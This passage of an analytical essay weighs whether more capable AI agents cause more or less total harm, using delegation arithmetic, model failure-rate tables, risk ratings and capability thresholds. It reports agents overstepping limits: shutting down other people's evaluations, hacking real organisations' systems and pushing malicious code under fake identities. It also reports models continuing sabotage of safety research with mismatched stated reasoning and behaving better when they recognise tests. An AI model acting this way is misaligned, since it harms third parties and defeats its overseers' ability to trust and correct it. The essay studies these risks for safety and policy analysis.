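On the same tasks, the better agent does a quarter of the harm. If its owner responds by giving it five times as many tasks, it does slightly more harm than the weaker agent did. If each failure is also three times as bad, it does almost four times as much harm as the weaker agent.

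Total harm is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the harm per failure. The failure rate fell to a quarter, so total harm rises only if the product of the other two more than quadruples. That product grows fivefold in the third row and fifteenfold in the last. Harm per task stays below the weaker agent's 0.02 in every row, so the agent could look safer to its owner on each task even when total harm to the public rises.

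The result also depends on who would otherwise have done the extra 4,000 tasks. Suppose people used to do them, failing 1% of the time and causing one unit of harm per failure. Their failures caused 40 units of harm and the weaker agent's caused 20, for a total of 60. When the better agent takes over all the tasks, the total falls to 25. Harm from AI rises by 5 units, but harm from all sources falls by 35. If the owner also gives the agent wider access, so that each failure causes three units of harm, the total is 75, which is more than the 60 before the handover. If nobody would have done the extra tasks, both the harm and the benefit from them are new.

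### The mountain guide

In April 2026, Anthropic used a similar example to explain the risk from Mythos Preview. By essentially every available measure, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model the company had trained, but Anthropic thought it likely posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous places, so the extra danger can outweigh the extra care.

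A seasoned guide is still the safer choice on an easy climb, so the comparison mostly applies when more capable models are given more freedom, as in the last row of the table. But two of Anthropic's reasons for thinking the model riskier would apply even without that extra freedom. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly, especially if it is good at hacking. It also tends to solve problems in ways ordinary users find harder to follow, so they are less likely to notice when something is wrong.

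Anthropic's remaining reason is that people have an incentive to watch a more capable model less closely, because it can do useful work without them. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) suggests what may follow. It combined 18 experiments on people working with older kinds of automation. More automation improved performance as long as the system worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely once the system moved from helping people analyze information to choosing what to do.

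An AI agent usually crosses that line when its user stops being an operator. The experiments predate such agents, but they suggest that giving up control has mixed effects even when ability stays the same. Routine work can go better, but the rare breakdown can do more harm.

Inattention alone would have to be severe to cancel a large gain in reliability. Suppose the weaker agent fails once in 50 tasks, or 20 times in 1,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of those failures, so 4 get through. The better agent fails once in 200 tasks, or 5 times in 1,000, but the reviewer gets bored. The reviewer's catch rate would have to fall to 20% for 4 of those 5 failures to get through. If the company stops reviewing the work altogether, all 5 get through, which is slightly worse than before the upgrade. A company that wants the full benefit of a better agent therefore has to keep checking its work, even though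 checking will seem less and less worthwhile.

### Failure rates across generations

To isolate the effect of ability, we need tests that give every model the same task and permissions. Anthropic has run one such test on several of its models. In it, the agent is partway through a difficult job on a simulated computer system, under time pressure and with no human to ask. It fails if it does something destructive that nobody authorized, such as disrupting other users, or if it gives up without properly looking for a safe solution.

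*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, lists these failure rates:

| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

Mythos Preview's 0.8% failure rate consists of 0.3% destructive actions and 0.5% giving up too soon. The rate fell about thirtyfold from Opus 4.5. If failures in real work fell as much, the stakes would have to grow about thirtyfold to cancel the improvement.

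In another test, Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut each session off just before that point and let Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose the next action. Mythos Preview was destructive less often, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions they used.

Better training may explain part of this progress. Anthropic revised its training of Mythos Preview several times because of reckless behavior, so safeguards changed as ability rose. However, even before some of the most effective changes, early versions of the model were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June 2026, took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but was less aligned overall than the company's more capable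 recent models. Both findings are what we would expect if ability helps, though neither isolates the effect of ability.

Some results go the other way. Outside testers gave models a record of work in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research in small ways, and asked them to continue. Opus 4.6 continued the sabotage in 3% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, compared with 12% for an early version of Mythos Preview and 7% for a later one. When the early version continued the sabotage, its stated reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. A model would rarely meet this situation unless it had started the sabotage itself, so the test doesn't measure everyday risk, but it does show that one kind of bad behavior can become more common while another becomes rarer.

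Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of the transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected what it did. The figure for Opus 5, released in July, was 32%. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for hardly trying to estimate how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. If newer models are more careful only when they think someone is testing them, the real decline in failures is smaller than the measured decline.

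### Incidents with capable agents

In real use, the number of incidents rose even though the failure rate fell. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. The company says reckless use of tools had become less frequent than with earlier models. It attributes the larger number of incidents mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behavior in the early versions. This is the pattern in the third row of the delegation table, where harm per task falls and total harm rises.

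More serious incidents came to light that summer. In cybersecurity tests between January and July, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. The instructions said the agents had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. The safeguards that normally block hacking were off, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, spread across six runs. These failures were very serious but very rare, at about one in 23,500 transcripts. The true rate may be higher, because the search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

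These incidents are hard to classify as either competence failures or capability-enabled harms. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. If that was an honest mistake, a more perceptive model would not have made it. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier parts of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but during the task it interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and counts it as misalignment, along with recklessness, meaning the willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

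Greater ability would not necessarily have prevented the harm, and the model needed considerable hacking skill to cause it. But ability does not make such behavior inevitable. When Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and for Mythos 5.1, which was more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's best guess is that changes in training explain the improvement.

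The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' hacking safeguards switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none were among the 44 with the other five models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

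The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because errors in the instructions sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. One agent also left accounts and messages that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

AISI had also given earlier generations of models internet access and had judged the risk acceptable. It did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Their permissions stayed roughly the same, but the more capable agents used them in ways that AISI had never seen before. So better agents are not always safer, even when their permissions stay the same, because some harms from broad access are possible only once an agent is skilled enough to use that access.

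### Anthropic's risk ratings in 2026

Anthropic publishes an overall rating of the risk from misaligned models, so readers can follow one company's view over most of a year. The rating covers the risk that a model will use its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results, and so make a later catastrophe more likely.

| Date in 2026 | Main model or report | Rating |
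|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July | Opus 5 | Very low |
| August | Risk report on several models | Low |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Most of the increase in risk shown in the table may come from how Anthropic assessed it, rather than from the models' greater ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5, whose risk the company had rated "very low" in June. It also covers a somewhat more capable internal model, but Anthropic did not give that as the reason for the change. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company pointed to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor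 chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

That was a reasonable response to the incidents, but because of it we can't use the step from "very low" to "low" to judge how risk changes from one model to the next. The labels are also coarse. Anthropic first described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, then corrected this to "very low" to match the rest of the document.

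The April rating is better evidence about the effect of ability, because Anthropic was comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models. The method in the August report helps explain how a better-aligned model could get a worse rating. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, describes how the method splits each part of the risk into three factors: the probability that the model acts badly, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. If a new model is half as likely to act badly but could do three times the harm, and the safeguards work as well as before, the risk is 1.5 times what it was.

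These estimates assume that Anthropic would usually notice a badly behaved model. Mowshowitz doubts this, because the company found its first three incidents only after problems at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. Outside checks have been limited too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

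Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk for November "remains 'low.'" Mythos 5.2 was more capable than Mythos 5.1, so the rating did not rise with every improvement. But "low" is a broad category, and the risk could have risen or fallen a good deal without changing the rating.

The ratings also leave out a large part of the risk. The threat model in Anthropic's April document does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people, and according to Mowshowitz the August one also excludes honest mistakes. If agents broke fewer things by accident between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.2, these ratings would not show it. The risk from misuse probably rises, since a more capable agent is also more useful to criminals, so we can't assume that the omitted risk falls overall.

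The ratings reflect what people let the models do as well as what the models can do. In April, Anthropic said it would consider this kind of harm very unlikely if AI could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything it did. It would consider the harm more likely if AI routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

### Three curves for one capability

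As AI agents have become more capable, the total risk of harm from them has probably fallen where their permissions have stayed fixed and narrow. For example, an agent might be able to edit files only in a single project, with a person reviewing each change. The best evidence is the thirtyfold drop in failures on Anthropic's test, though better training explains part of the drop and the models may have recognized the test. A highly skilled agent might eventually find ways around narrow permissions, which would raise the risk again.

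A risk reversal is plausible when an agent has broad permissions. With open internet access and no safeguards, a clumsy agent breaks things by accident, and a skilled one can do harm that the clumsy one could not. Both kinds of harm have occurred, but nobody has measured them on the same scale at several levels of ability, which is necessary to test whether total risk falls and then rises as ability increases. We therefore don't know whether accidents ever decline enough to lower total risk, or at what level of ability the risk would start to rise.

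If people give agents more autonomy as the agents become more capable, total harm rises whenever the stakes grow faster than the failure rate falls. This seems to have happened at Anthropic with Mythos Preview, when wider use led to more incidents despite fewer failures per task. One company's experience with one model does not establish a trend, but people have a strong incentive to delegate more as agents improve, and little reason to stop at the point where total harm is lowest. The benefits also grow with each task they delegate, so greater total harm does not by itself make delegation a mistake. If delegation does become a mistake, it will probably be because the tasks left to delegate add little value but a great deal of risk, causing a net-benefit reversal.

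This curve depends on managers' decisions as much as on the models. A company that upgrades its agent without changing the agent's tasks or supervision gets 5 units of harm in the delegation table instead of 75. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to describe how independently an agent behaves. These could help customers and regulators notice when a company has increased an agent's permissions along with its ability. After its incident, AISI decided to make its researchers justify giving an agent internet access each time, instead of allowing it by default.

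If only catastrophes count as risk, risk most likely rises with ability from the start. An agent that loses track of a long task cannot carry out a complicated plan to sabotage safety research or escape its developer's control. As it gets better at long tasks, such plans become possible, and broader permissions give it more opportunities to attempt them. Better alignment can slow the increase or reverse it for a while, but that effect comes from safeguards rather than ability. The useful work that agents do, including safety research, counts as a benefit, so autonomy can produce at most a reversal in net benefit here.

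The exception is an agent that already controls something that could cause a catastrophe. A system that could launch missiles would be dangerous because of its incompetence, so making it more reliable would at first reduce even the risk of catastrophe. But almost all of that danger comes from the system's permission to launch, which the people in charge could revoke without improving the system.

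## Choosing the label once the curve is known

Someone who wants to speed up risk-reducing capabilities and slow down risk-increasing ones can use the risk curve to label each capability. A capability is risk-increasing at a given level if a small improvement from there would raise the risk, and risk-reducing if it would lower the risk.

In a net-benefit reversal, the capability is risk-increasing at every level, but it may still be worth having. In case A, for example, a level 3 system is worth 33 units to someone with a harm weight of 1. All of that value comes from the benefits, so a developer who wants to build a more capable system has to argue for it on grounds such as income, convenience or knowledge rather than safety. People with different harm weights will stop at different levels without any of them being mistaken.

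In a risk reversal, the label changes at the capability level where risk is lowest. Below that level, even someone who cares only about safety should want the system to become more capable. How much people value the benefits doesn't affect where that level lies. It moves only if the harms turn out to grow or shrink at different rates than assessors thought, or if assessors count different harms. In case B, where risk falls until level 2, someone who counts only catastrophes may find no initial fall in risk. If so, they and someone who counts all harms will give the same level 1 system opposite labels, and both will be right, so a label is of little use without a list of the harms it covers.

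The advice to increase capability until risk reaches its minimum assumes that people will use the system however bad it is. But a hospital can switch off a poor diagnostic tool, which is the safer choice if its doctors would do less harm without the tool than with the safest version of it.

The advice for a net-benefit reversal also has a limit, because it covers how capable a system should be but not how fast to get there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model shows that moving quickly through dangerous levels can lower total risk if society is going to pass through them anyway.

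The label describes the next improvement, not the system as a whole. A level 4 system in case B is past the minimum, but withdrawing it would do harm if people went back to a level 0 system.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a government wrongly labels case B as risk-increasing and holds it at level 0. People suffer 36 units of harm when 16 was possible, so the mistake adds 20 units. If the government instead mistakes case A for case B and raises it to level 2 to make it safer, it adds 4 units of harm.

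A government that is unsure which case it faces can weigh these costs. If p is the probability of case B, moving from level 0 to level 2 changes the expected harm by

4 × (1 − p) − 20 × p

This is negative when p is above 1/6. So even someone who cares only about safety, and who thinks case B is unlikely, may have reason to build. That person should not build all the way to level 2, though, as the expected harms show:

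| Probability of case B | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level with the least expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 18 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 32.4 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 1.9 |

The less likely case B is, the sooner the developer should stop. Stopping early also leaves more room to correct a mistake, because the developer can train a more capable model later but cannot recall one that anyone can download.

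The 20-to-4 ratio comes from invented numbers, and a real capability could have the reverse ratio. The ratio also depends on where people stop. Someone who mistakes case A for case B and overshoots to level 5 adds 25 units of harm. The 4 units are a loss only to someone who puts little value on the benefits. Level 2 in case A brings 32 units of benefit, so a person would need a harm weight above 8 to prefer level 0.

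### Thresholds with no lower limit

AI companies mostly manage severe risks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of capability it tracks. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development as well if it reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

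OpenAI had to apply that threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded to both events by pausing some training for two weeks and putting its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

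This is how a threshold should work when risk rises with capability, but there is no corresponding threshold for low capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable, because such a model should not be able to contribute much to severe harm. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. By the same reasoning, the level 0 system in case B would pass, although it does more harm than any other system up to level 5.

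That is mostly reasonable for the harms these companies have in mind. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incompetent chatbot is very unlikely to cause either, so for most systems the risk of such harm probably rises with capability from the start, and an upper limit is enough. Google DeepMind also has separate practices for other risks. But an AI system that already controls something dangerous, such as a power grid, also needs a minimum level of ability.

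A system can be below the threshold and still be less safe than it could be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced capabilities neglects harms from the abilities and limitations of current models. Its list of intolerable risks includes system failures and large-scale discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks. An assessor who used that list would be more likely to notice harms that shrink as systems improve.

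*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes working back from an acceptable level of risk to a limit on capability. An assessor who does this could also find a lower limit, as in case B. The paper discusses only upper limits, and observes that companies setting them tended to consider whether a capability could cause great harm and neglect how likely that harm was.

Thresholds also leave out the harm a model prevents. OpenAI hopes that models with Astra's skills will help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But its threshold depends only on what the model could do in an attack, so the same model would be Critical even if it prevented more attacks than it enabled. This makes sense for deciding when to add safeguards, because attackers remain dangerous even if defenders gain more. However, we can't infer from a "Critical" label whether the capability raises or lowers the total risk from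 cyberattacks.

OpenAI recognizes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". It lists several claims that could support the conclusion that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, including that the model can't carry out harmful tasks by itself and that it lacks the access it would need. The first claim stops being true as models improve, but the second can remain true after an upgrade if permissions stay narrow. The second therefore suits autonomy better, since ordinary failures seem to become rarer as agents improve.

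### Restricting one capability at a time

A threshold applies to a whole model, but governments can restrict some capabilities and promote others. Forethought considers automated AI research the most worrying capability, because it could make progress so fast that society has little time to respond. It proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power and aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train other kinds of AI. Governments would use grants, prizes and purchase commitments to encourage the most helpful kinds, including AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation and negotiating agreements.

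Forethought would like AI to become superhuman in these helpful areas before more dangerous systems arrive. It therefore treats AI in these areas as reducing risk at every level up to superhuman, which may not be true of policy advice. If good advice makes a later lie more believable, as in the earlier example of the politician's AI adviser, greater skill at policy advice could start to increase risk past some point. Because this depends partly on the adviser's motives, a funder might promote such systems up to the level where people can still check their advice, and require stronger evidence of honesty beyond it.

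Forethought acknowledges that its rules might miss a dangerous capability and that outsiders might modify a permitted model to add a forbidden one. It still thinks that slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities could be worth accepting to get helpful ones, partly because the helpful ones could reduce existential risk. This claim is about total risk after subtracting the harm AI averts, so an assessor who counts only the harm AI causes would miss that reduction.

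Anthropic has tried the narrower approach of restricting one capability inside a general-purpose model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect certain kinds of request. Some detect requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the infrastructure for large training runs. In the Claude apps, these requests now go to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

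Anthropic was willing to offer everyone Opus 4.8's help with this kind of work, but not Fable 5's, which amounts to a judgment about the level of capability. Unlike a single label for the whole capability, a rule based on level can fit a capability that becomes harmful only past a certain point.

In the first version of the restriction, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected that this misled users and looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's lead than a safety measure, especially since the limits on cybersecurity and biology were visible. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. A hidden limit would also have misled anyone measuring the risk curve, because an outside tester who found that Fable 5 was bad at designing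 training runs could not have known whether it lacked the ability or a safeguard was limiting it.

Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, wanted roughly the opposite restriction. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he argued that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else should have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't ..." he wrote. Meanwhile, Anthropic was using Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, in its own research.

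Howard and Anthropic both think help with AI development increases risk, but they disagree about whose use of it adds the most. Howard is right that helping a company catch up does not immediately make the best model better. But the best model does improve once that company overtakes the leader, and until then more companies have powerful models, perhaps with weaker safeguards. A single risk curve cannot settle the disagreement, because the curve for the same capability can differ between companies.

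### Two companies' decisions on persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a possible source of severe harm in April 2025. It now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible path to severe harm, the capability can be measured, the threat is severe enough, people could not have caused the harm without advanced AI, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on measures such as banning political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

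Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and this would plausibly add harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind kept the threshold in the April 2026 version of the framework but still calls it exploratory. The company recommends less protection against theft for such a model than for one that automates AI research, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself.

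OpenAI's position has also become less clear. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document describing how the company complies with Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets three levels of severity for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring use after release than by testing models beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its main framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, which were still hypothetical when most of the document was written in 2023.

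Neither company thinks more persuasive models are safer. They disagree about how severe the harm could be and how best to prevent it. The evidence on persuasion partly supports OpenAI, because whether persuasive AI does good currently depends more on safeguards and the mix of uses than on how persuasive it is. But OpenAI cannot monitor an open model that someone runs on their own computer, and cheap training can make even a small open model persuasive.

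Measuring persuasion is worthwhile whether or not it belongs on a list of catastrophic risks. Without regular tests, nobody would notice if corrections stopped improving while deceptions kept getting more effective. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both efficacy and propensity, roughly how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. Measuring them separately helps distinguish a model's skill from the effect of its safeguards. For example, the conspiracy experiments couldn't measure how well GPT-5.2 misleads people because it refused to try.

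### Does a regulator need only net value?

A regulator might reply that only the net benefit matters. People should be free to use a system if its benefits outweigh its weighted harms, and otherwise it should stay off the market. On this view, whether the risk fell before it rose helps explain the net benefit but shouldn't affect the decision.

For a single decision about whether to allow a system, the regulator is right. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also takes benefits into account. It defines risk as harm alone but suggests that greater benefits can justify a higher limit on risk. Shipping regulators, for example, worked out how much benefit an activity must bring to outweigh one expected death. They took the ratio from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. The paper warns that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

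But regulators also decide who must reduce a risk, who has to prove what, and which research deserves public money. For those decisions they need to know how the risk itself changes.

Many industries have a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means operators must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Suppose this duty applied to a level 1 system in case B, which has a risk of 19. Upgrading it to level 2 would cut the risk to 16, so the duty could require the upgrade as a safety measure. In case A, an upgrade could never satisfy the duty, and the operator would need better filters or narrower permissions instead. With a harm weight of 1, the upgrade raises net value in both cases, so net value can't be used to tell them apart.

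The direction of the risk also affects who should carry the burden of proof. In a net-benefit reversal, a developer who improves a system exposes other people to more danger, so it is fair to ask the developer to show that the benefits justify it. In a risk reversal, improvements make the system safer until risk reaches its minimum. Before that point, anyone who wants to block an improvement is asking people to accept avoidable harm, and should have to explain why. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies also have a strong incentive to decide after the fact that a risk is acceptable. A company that reports only net value can do this by raising its estimate of the benefits, which outsiders would find hard to check.

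Public funding for safety raises a similar issue. Moving case A from level 0 to level 2 adds 28 units of net value for someone with a harm weight of 1, so private investors may be willing to fund it. But the same move increases harm by 4 units, so it would be a bad use of money from a fund for reducing AI risk. In case B, the same move would be a good use of that fund's money.

Risk alone should not guide every decision, though. Critics of the "reasonably practicable" duty say it is vague, encourages harmful caution and holds back innovation. A regulator who considered only risk would keep case A at level 0 and give up all its benefits. The regulator therefore needs both the risk curve and the net value, and should use each for the decisions that depend on it.

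### A record to fill in

An assessor can set out the basis for a label in six entries, which the table gives for persuasion and autonomy. Autonomy has two columns because its label depends on which harms are counted.

| | Persuasion | Autonomy: everyday failures | Autonomy: catastrophes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms counted | False beliefs that the AI causes, whether by deception or by mistake | Destructive actions and jobs abandoned too soon | Sabotage and loss of control that could lead to a catastrophe |
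| Safeguards and use assumed | Weak safeguards; a fixed mix of truthful and deceptive use | Fixed, narrow permissions; training differed between models | Fixed safeguards and permissions |
| Levels observed | GPT-4o and several models tested in early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | None under fixed conditions |
| Direction of each component | Deception rises; honest mistakes are unclear | Competence failures fall from 25% to 0.8%; capability-enabled harms unmeasured | Capability-enabled harms probably rise; competence failures negligible unless the agent controls something dangerous |
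| Harm weight | Not needed for the label. For GPT-4o without safeguards, a weight of 1 requires 53% truthful use to break even, and a weight of 3 requires 77% | Not needed for the label | Not needed for the label, but determines how much useful work would justify the risk |
| Label | Risk-increasing, provisionally | Probably risk-reducing over the levels observed | Risk-increasing, most likely |

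The entry for levels observed limits how far the label applies. Mythos Preview had the lowest failure rate of the three agents, but that does not show that a still more capable agent would be safer. If capability-enabled harms are already growing, the failure rate could reach its minimum just beyond the last model tested and then rise.

We cannot choose a label for agents with broad permissions until someone measures both kinds of harm on the same scale. Until then, neither a developer who wants to improve these agents nor an opponent can claim to know whether the improvement would make them safer or more dangerous. The sensible course is therefore to improve the agents in small steps and measure both kinds of harm after each one.

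An assessor should also redo the record when the conditions change, even if the model does not. Under a similar rule, OpenAI may review an existing model again if it releases the model's weights or lets customers train it further. An agent that is risk-reducing when it can edit files in only one project needs a new assessment before anyone gives it open internet access.
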